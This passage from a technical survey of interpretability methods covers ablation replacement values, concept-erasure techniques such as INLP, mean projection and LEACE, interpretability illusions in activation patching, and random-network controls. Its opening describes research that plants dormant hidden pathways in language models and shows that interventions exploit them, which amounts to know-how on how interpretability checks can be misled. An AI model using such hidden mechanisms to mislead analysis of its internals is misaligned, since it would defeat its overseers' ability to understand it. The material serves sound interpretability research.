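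In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained interventions to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathway. On a subject-verb agreement task, where GPT-2's natural mechanism was easier to find, the share was at most 7%.

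Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task, where about 30% of successes relied on this when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. But their test caught at most 2.6% of planted successes in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so hidden pathways could be more common than they found.

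None of this tests optimal ablation directly. Liu and Chen's interventions insert a different value for each input to change the answer, while an optimal constant is the same for every input and is chosen to preserve the answer. The constant is therefore much less likely to exploit a hidden route, though it could still open one that gets the answer from other components. Liu and Chen's check should also work for optimal ablation, by holding later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs and seeing whether the gap grows.

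Using only natural-looking activations is difficult because, as Grant and colleagues point out, mixing two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but combining the 1 from each gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to one component creates a combination the model has never seen, because the other activations still reflect the original input. Distance from natural activations is also a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that interventions using a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

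Some recent work takes the opposite approach and tests the worst case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a model's weights into small parts and counts a part as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same no matter how much of that part is removed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained their decomposition of a small language model to withstand the most damaging combination of partial removals. Passing this test is much stronger evidence that a part is irrelevant than being replaceable by a tuned constant, but a part may fail only because of a combination that never occurs naturally.

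### Which value suits which claim?

Counterfactual ablation is usually the best way to test whether a model uses one specific detail, such as which name appeared first, because it changes almost nothing else. It requires closely matched prompts, which don't always exist. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so most of the replacement activations come from the wrong word.

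Optimal ablation is better suited to claims about broader abilities, where matched prompts are hard to write. A large gap under optimal ablation is strong evidence that the model needs the information, since no other constant would do less damage. The experimenter should fit the constant on one set of prompts and measure the gap on another.

Zeroing or resampling an activation can be enough to support a claim that the model doesn't need it. If either one barely changes the model's predictions, the optimal gap must also be small, so there is no need to search for a better constant. However, backup components can still hide the model's dependence on the activation by compensating when it is deleted.

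Zero ablation is a good way to test whether a component can be removed altogether, while mean ablation tests whether a fixed vector can replace it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used both methods in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for completing acronyms. They could cut about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but with mean ablation they cut 33% and kept 100% accuracy, even though only two attention heads were left. GPT-2 evidently needed the average output of many heads but not the variation in that output.

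Zero is also a natural choice for a sparse autoencoder feature, because the feature's coefficient is already zero on most inputs. This assumes that the experimenter keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Zero has no such special meaning for a direction in the residual stream, so the average is a safer default there.

When it isn't clear which replacement value to use, trying several takes little compute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads in GPT-2 small from the damage each caused when ablated alone. Accuracy was 0.603 when activations were replaced with zeros and 0.753 when they were replaced with means, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead varies the strength of a single replacement, from one to four times its normal size.

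## Was the concept removed, and nothing else?

Even with a good replacement value, an ablation is a fair test of a concept only if it removes the whole concept and nothing else. Researchers call these requirements completeness and selectivity. If part of the concept remains, the model can keep using it, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model never needed the concept. If the ablation also removes other information, the model's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

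The grammar experiments on BERT show how much the erasure method matters. When Elazar and colleagues removed dependency labels, which record a word's grammatical role (subject, object and so on), BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. When other researchers repeated the experiment with more precise methods, accuracy fell only to 79% or 87%.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Amnesic probing, the method behind the original result, compares the damage from deleting a concept's directions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. If deleting random directions does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept.

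A second control checks selectivity by giving the true labels back to the model. Elazar and colleagues added 32 numbers to each edited activation to represent the correct label, then trained these numbers and the output layer while keeping the rest of BERT fixed. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the earlier drop.

Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech, 92.7% for fine part of speech and only 73.8% for dependency labels. Deleting dependency labels had clearly removed other information too. The 92.7% for fine part of speech is also worse than it looks, because the extra training and labels raised even an unedited BERT three or four points above its usual 94.1%. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a retrained output layer may use the labels to make up for other losses.

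### Three ways to erase a concept

The original experiment used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deletes a concept in rounds, with a new probe each time. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, explains that one projection is rarely enough because several directions can each partly predict the same concept. Each round deletes one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 dependency labels delete 738 directions.

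In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues argue that INLP needs so many rounds because it picks poor directions. Its classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes and so depends mostly on the activations nearest the boundary. They propose mean projection, which averages the activations in each class and deletes the direction from one average to the other. Removing gender from a set of word vectors took one projection with this method and 10 to 15 with INLP. INLP also changed the vectors in other ways, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues reproduced these side effects by adding random projections to their own method.

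*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which also makes the class averages equal but changes the activations as little as possible.

A small example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose a verb's activation has two entries. The first is number plus tense, and the second is tense alone. Number is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and tense is +1 for past and −1 for present. All four combinations are equally common, and we want to delete number.

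| Verb | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, past | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Plural, present | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular, past | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Singular, present | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

INLP's first classifier predicts grammatical number perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first. After INLP projects out that direction, plural verbs still have higher values on average, and a new classifier can get three of the four verbs right. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and, with it, the information about tense.

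The average plural activation is (1, 0) and the average singular one is (−1, 0), so mean projection deletes the first entry. Tense remains in the second entry, but a later layer that read tense from the first entry would lose it. LEACE subtracts only the part of the first entry that grammatical number accounts for, and tense remains in both entries.

LEACE has a closed form, meaning that a formula gives the answer directly and there is no classifier to train:

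r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated, P keeps only the directions that vary with the concept's labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. LEACE thus moves an activation along the same line as mean projection, but only as far as the best linear estimate of the concept requires.

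LEACE relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class average, so with the usual (convex) loss functions, its average loss can't be lower than if every activation were at its class average. If these averages are all the same, using the activations can't reduce the loss below that of the best constant guess.

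Mean projection satisfies the same condition, so it removes the concept just as completely in this sense. But LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change possible for a linear edit that equalises the averages. In the example, the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

### What happened to the BERT results

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). The table gives word accuracy after the targeted deletion, then after deleting the same number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.12%.

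| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, 2025 | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the 2025 INLP runs, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so by the rule for the random control, there was no longer evidence that BERT used those two. This is probably because INLP deleted so many directions. For dependency labels it deleted 779, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, so the matching random deletion left nothing. The score of 4.67% is presumably what BERT gets from an empty vector by making the same guess every time. Elazar and colleagues had reported the same score after deleting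 820 directions in a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict.

INLP's directions overlap, so deleting them removes fewer dimensions than there are directions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the word, deleting 738 INLP directions removed only 425 independent dimensions. Random directions almost never overlap in this way, so the supposedly equal random deletion was much larger. The failed control therefore shows that the INLP experiment was uninformative, not that BERT ignores grammar.

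Mean projection and LEACE deleted only 41 directions for dependency labels, and the model appeared to depend on the labels less as a result. Accuracy fell by 87 points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. For fine part of speech, the drops were 82, 29 and 23 points, and for coarse part of speech they were 32, 7 and 4. Incomplete removal probably doesn't explain the smaller drops, because new linear probes trained after either deletion predicted dependency labels with 14.3% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for guessing the most common label.

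Removing any of the three properties still lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does. The evidence that the model depends on dependency labels is now stronger, even though the drop with LEACE is less than a tenth of its original size. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% in every case, compared with 87.1% for dependency labels after INLP. Dependency labels caused the largest drop in the original experiment, but fine part of speech caused the largest drop with the newer methods.

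The differences between kinds of words also replicated fairly well. With the target word hidden, Elazar and colleagues found that removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT had started replacing grammatical words with content words, for instance "and" with "rotate". In the 2025 experiment, which left the words visible, mean projection and LEACE both lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points while barely affecting nouns and verbs. The test seems to have included very few words of some kinds, so the exact figures for each kind are unreliable.

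The random control is now too easy to pass. In the version with hidden words, mean projection for dependency labels left activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals (1 means the same direction), while the random deletion left them at 0.97. The targeted deletion changed the activations much more, which may explain some of its extra damage. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report only one run per method and couldn't obtain the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so their comparison doesn't recheck the original finding that removing phrase boundaries changes almost nothing.

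The erasure method can also change where a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP had removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE had removed only 17.

In larger models, *LEACE* removed part of speech from the input to every layer, fitting each deletion on activations that the earlier deletions had altered. It compared the LEACE method with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that also makes class averages equal but doesn't account for correlations between directions. LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023, normally needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text. This rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while random deletion had no visible effect. Both methods remove all linear information about part of speech, so SAL's extra damage must come from something other than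 the loss of that information.

Even LEACE doesn't seem to have been fully selective in this experiment. Two of the four Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, needed 3.57 and 3.20 bits after the deletions, while a model that used only word frequencies would have needed 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the deletions probably pushed later layers into states they couldn't handle, which is a form of spoofing.

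### Concepts that occur together

Removing only one concept is hardest when it usually occurs with another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a classifier that predicts a person's profession from an activation with one entry for profession and one for gender. The classifier reads only the profession entry, so removing gender shouldn't affect it. But Kumar and colleagues prove that if profession and gender are correlated among the people nearest the boundary between men and women, a max-margin probe for gender will also use the profession entry. It does so even if the gender entry alone predicts gender perfectly, because using both entries widens the gap between men and women.

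Suppose the gender probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry represents profession and the second represents gender. Two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses the sign of the first entry gave both people the same profession before the projection. It now gives them different ones, so trying to remove gender has made the classifier depend on gender when it didn't before.

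To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. Accuracy on two tweet-classification tasks fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken each of these drops as evidence that the classifier depended on the concept.

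Stopping INLP early isn't a safe solution. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial task where the concept agreed with the correct answer 80% of the time. The original classifier didn't use the concept at all, but by the time accuracy first began to fall, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points.

Mean projection and LEACE can also remove more than the intended concept. If most women in the data are nurses and most men are not, the average activations for women and men differ in profession as well as gender, and making the averages equal removes part of both. When profession predicts gender, no method can remove every linear trace of gender and keep profession intact, because a linear classifier that can read profession can use it to predict gender better than a constant guess. Researchers can address this by fitting the eraser on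 data where gender and profession are unrelated, but they can only balance the concepts they have thought to label.

Recent results show that the problem persists with newer probes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) trained probes on data in which the target concept was correlated with an irrelevant one, then measured how much the probes responded to the irrelevant concept. This sensitivity was 0.63 in one language model and 0.83 in another on restaurant reviews with the stronger of two correlations. Erasing the irrelevant concept first reduced these figures to 0.14 and 0.34. Decoding performance hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at performance wouldn't have noticed which concept a probe was using.

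### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the two requirements into scores in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and tried to alter its representation of whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, without changing its representation of the grammatical number of the nearby noun, "keys". To check both, they trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, on unedited activations from balanced data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated.

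If a concept has k possible values, and a validation probe assigns them probabilities p after the deletion, then

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × D(p, uniform)

where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A complete deletion should leave the probe assigning every value the same probability. If it still gives "plural" a probability of 90%, D is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. For a concept that should stay unchanged,

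selectivity = 1 − D(before, after)/m

where m is the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 90% to 72%, D is 0.18, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.8. Canby and colleagues combine the scores into a reliability score using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Here it is 0.32. Without this, an intervention that did nothing would get a respectable average from its perfect selectivity.

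They compared methods that remove number with methods that switch it from singular to plural or the reverse. These are the results for BERT's last layer, at the strength that gave each method its best reliability:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
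| AlterRep | Switches number, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal most impairs a linear classifier. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activation across their decision boundaries. FGSM changes the activation by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. Methods that switched grammatical number were more reliable in nearly every layer than methods that removed it, and they generally changed BERT's choice of verb more. An incomplete deletion can therefore make a model look less dependent on a concept than it is.

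INLP's low score is compatible with the near-perfect removal in the amnesic probing experiments because the two tests differ. Elazar and colleagues trained a new classifier on the edited activations, which tests whether anyone could still recover the concept. Canby and colleagues used a classifier trained beforehand on normal activations. That classifier is more like the model's own later layers, which also aren't retrained after the deletion.

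The low scores may also reflect a problem with deleting this kind of concept at all. No English sentence has a subject noun that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural activation that a deletion should produce. Canby and colleagues suspect that their probes gave unreliable answers on such unfamiliar activations. If so, part of the apparent incompleteness comes from the measurement. Similarly, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of methods for estimating how concepts affect a model's predictions, tests LEACE only on disease detection, because a patient can lack a symptom but removing gender or occupation has no equally clear meaning.

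Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On sentences from Wikipedia, AlterRep's completeness was high in both models (0.95 and 0.995), but its selectivity was 0.65 in Llama and only 0.32 in Pythia. Their own method uses no probe. It changes the activation to raise the logit of the desired verb, such as "are", and lower that of the original, such as "is". Its reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia.

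That makes it a good way to control the output, but weak evidence about what the model uses. Khorasani and colleagues normally apply it at the last layer, where it amounts to editing the answer directly, so the change of verb can't show that the model had been using grammatical number. They tested only methods that switch a concept's value, so we don't know how mean projection and LEACE would score in these models.

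### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making class averages equal stops linear classifiers from detecting the concept, but the layers of a transformer aren't linear. Suppose one class has activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. But an MLP layer can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which is 2 for every member of the first class and 0 for every member of the second. The concept is still fully available to the next layer, even though the deletion meets its guarantee.

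Real activations contain such traces too. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, linear classifiers predicted it with about 35% accuracy after INLP and 34% after mean projection, close to chance for three classes. A nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

Later layers can also make a removed concept linearly readable again. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one BERT layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removing it from higher layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. Removal from the first seven layers may have left nonlinear traces that later layers could use, or the information may have come through BERT's special marker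 tokens, which they hadn't edited. Either way, if a linear probe can't detect a concept at the edited layer, that doesn't show that the rest of the model has lost it.

The risk that the model can still use a deleted concept depends on what comes after the deletion. If only a linear readout remains, LEACE's guarantee covers everything the readout could use. If several layers remain, the experimenter should also train nonlinear probes on the edited activations and linear probes on later layers. Canby and colleagues found that interventions based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable in BERT's layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This is consistent with BERT representing grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers.

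A more powerful eraser can be less selective, as with FGSM, whose selectivity in BERT's last layer was 0.40. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more expressive intervention may remove more of the concept but also do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to interpret. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can reliably hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

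An ablation only has to hide the concept from the rest of one model. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off. It trains erasers of different strengths, then trains new classifiers on the results to measure how much of the concept and how much other useful information remain.

*MUtE* (2026) derives erasers that in theory remove a concept perfectly while keeping as much other information as possible. Its practical version relies on the observation that many concepts in language models behave like rigid shifts, meaning the activations for two values of the concept form clouds of the same shape in different places. Moving these clouds on top of each other removes the nonlinear traces as well, but it isn't enough when the clouds have different shapes, as in the ReLU example.

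## If behaviour changes, did the intact model use the concept?

An ablation can remove exactly the intended direction and change the model's behaviour even if the intact model never used that direction. The experiment measures what an altered network does, and the alteration can activate a pathway to the output that is inactive on normal inputs. A researcher can also search so widely that they would find a direction that produces the effect even in an untrained network. The deletion may also damage the model generally, so that it fails the test task along with many others.

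### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a later layer adds it to the logit for "are". The first entry is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. Neither contributes to the intact model's output, and deleting either one alone doesn't change that output.

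Suppose we now delete the direction halfway between them, v = (0.707, 0.707). For a plural subject, h = (2, 0) and h·v = 1.414, so the projection subtracts 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). Nothing remains along v, so the deletion is complete. The logit for "are" falls by 1, but only because the deletion pushes the dormant entry from 0 to −1, a value it never normally takes, and the size of that push depends on the disconnected entry.

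Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They describe it for activation patching, which copies the amount of a direction from one prompt's run into another's. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a version with a third entry that carries the real signal. Input A has the activation (2, 0, 1), input B has (0, 0, 0), and the output is the second entry plus the third. Copying the amount of v = (0.707, 0.707, 0) from A into B gives (1, 1, 0), which raises B's output from 0 to 1, exactly A's output. The same direction is just as misleading in an ablation:

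| Intervention | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set the first entry to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Set the second entry to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Set the third entry to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set the amount of v to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set the amount of v to its average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting v has the same effect as deleting the third entry, although v doesn't include that entry. Using the average instead of zero doesn't help, since the two inputs still become indistinguishable. The table suggests fixing this by splitting the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, and testing each separately.

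### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small with the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The direction was meant to represent the order of the two names. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

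The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after patching. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "read" part of the residual stream is the part that the three main name mover heads can read.

| What was patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
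| Its ignored part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part that the model ignores leaves the residual stream direction with almost as much effect, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer.

The problem also occurs outside patching. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues subtracted an activation's projection on a vector, as in an ablation but without requiring the vector to have length one. With suitable vectors, this closely reproduced a known method for rewriting single facts. When they removed the part of each vector that has no effect on later layers, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. A researcher who saw only the original edit succeed could easily have concluded that the edited layer stored the fact.

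### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a good direction. Their example is a small network from the original paper, where an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The third entry carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Patching along this direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that changes the output only from 1 to 1.8. The direction has lost 80% of its effect, so it looks like an illusion.

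That result depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, and patching then gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. But the illusory direction (0.707, 0.707, 0) also passes this rescaled test, because the network's output depends on only one direction and trimming leaves both candidates pointing along it. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

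The reply's other objections concern the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a preference can halve without changing the answer, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the second fact's answer. This last objection is strong. The first two are weaker, since several components in GPT-2 usually contribute to the same task and a single one that removes nearly half the preference is notable. The IOI direction also worked on names and sentence templates that it hadn't been trained on.

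The deeper disagreement is over how to describe the intact network. In the three-entry example, A's activation contributes +1 to the output along (0.707, 0.707, 0) and −1 along (0.707, −0.707, 0). You can say that the first two entries do nothing, or that they contain two real contributions that cancel. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about the geometry of representations and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the axes of their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the natural one. They still think cancellation is unlikely, partly because they found equally misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

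Describing the two contributions as cancelling does little to show whether the model depends on a concept at a particular site, because together they leave the output unchanged. In practice the two sides differ little, since both found that the residual stream carries name order and that the MLP carries little or none of it. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

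### Comparing a part with the whole

One warning sign is a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-entry example, the parts contribute +1, −1 and +1, and the whole contributes 1. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together shift the output in the opposite direction.

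On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the final hidden state along a direction found by DAS moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Ordinary DAS also found effects at sites inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

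The MLP direction in GPT-2 clearly fails this standard, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole MLP layer. But passing doesn't prove that the mechanism is natural, since the misleading direction in the three-entry example has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

Most concept ablations take their direction from a probe or a difference of averages. The direction isn't trained on the size of the effect, so it isn't pushed towards a dormant part. Another option is to choose directions that vary independently of each other, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does. This would rule out the misleading split in the three-entry example, where the amounts along (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.707, −0.707, 0) are identical for every input.

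Liu and Chen, whose DAS directions readily used planted pathways, also tested a training penalty on unnatural activity in later layers as a remedy. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, for the types of planted pathway that DAS had tended to use, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on them from at least 98.5% to under 5%. When the researchers also prevented DAS from using the natural directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of those left still relied on planted pathways.

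Success after excluding the obvious direction doesn't always indicate a problem, though, because the model may spread the real signal over more directions than the researchers excluded. In an unmodified Pythia-6.9B, searches that excluded the main directions succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and the answer never depended on later neurons leaving their normal range.

### Would a random network give the same result?

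*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for chance matches. The 2025 paper also criticises causal methods, citing earlier studies that found circuits and matching high-level algorithms in random networks. Its own experiments use only probes, so they don't show how often an ablation would produce a false positive.

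The paper's basic remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks that can't contain the proposed mechanism. If B of these comparisons give scores T₁ to T_B and the real model scores T, then

p = (1 + the number of comparison scores at least as large as T) / (B + 1)

If the real model beats all 100 comparisons, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 comparisons, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

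The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Random layers preserve a lot of information about the input words, so a probe that does better than guessing doesn't show that the model learned to compute anything during training.

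A fully random network is an awkward comparison for an ablation because it can't do the task, so it has no accuracy to lose. Randomising one block is more practical, as with the random MLP weights in GPT-2. If a layer with random weights also contains a direction that changes the answer, finding one in the trained layer is weak evidence that the layer learned the concept.

Shuffling the concept labels is an even easier control. Suppose that deleting a fitted direction lowers accuracy by 12 points. The experimenter shuffles the labels 100 times, fits and deletes a new direction each time, and sees accuracy fall by at least 12 points twice. Counting the original result, p = 3/101, or about 0.03. Unlike the random-direction controls used in amnesic probing, this control repeats the search for a direction, so it accounts for drops in accuracy that the search can produce even when the labels are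 meaningless.

Each comparison tests a different alternative hypothesis, and the researcher should say which one. Shuffling the labels tests whether any labelling would have worked, but not whether the direction represents a correlated concept. Keeping the word embeddings and randomising the later blocks tests whether those blocks add anything to the information in the words. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the geographical coordinates of place names.

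The paper also recommends uncertainty estimates, which ablation studies often leave out. One method is the bootstrap, which redraws the test prompts many times with replacement and recalculates the effect each time. In the first run of the Llama experiment described earlier, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, a drop of 24 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 7 to 41 points if the two counts are treated as independent. Since both counts came from the same prompts, it would be more accurate to resample the prompts and keep each one's two results together. Uncertainty estimates don't help to choose between two explanations that fit the results equally well, which the paper describes as the more serious problem.

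### Specific deficits and general damage

Even a statistically solid effect may only mean that the deletion made the model worse at everything. Testing a second task helps, but one task may be easier to disrupt than the other. In the Claude experiment described earlier, the model lost reasoning but remained fluent. This could mean that reasoning needs the suppressed concepts, or that reasoning is more fragile and would fail first after any damage.

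Neuropsychologists deal with the same ambiguity by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first task and spares the second, while another injury does the reverse. Here is an invented example for a language model:

| | Verb agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 90% |
| Delete A | 55% | 88% |
| Delete B | 93% | 50% |

A difference in the amount of general damage cannot explain these results, assuming that more damage never improves either task. Agreement is worse after deleting A than after deleting B, so deleting A would have to cause more damage. Arithmetic should then be at least as bad after deleting A, but it is 38 points better.

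The pattern is convincing only if both tasks are hard enough for damage to cause a visible drop in performance, and if the differences in both columns are larger than their uncertainty. Missing the pattern doesn't prove general damage. If A is a concept that both tasks need, such as the difference between singular and plural, deleting it should impair both. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that unwanted effects on other tasks weaken a claim of specificity but may leave the effect on the target task intact.

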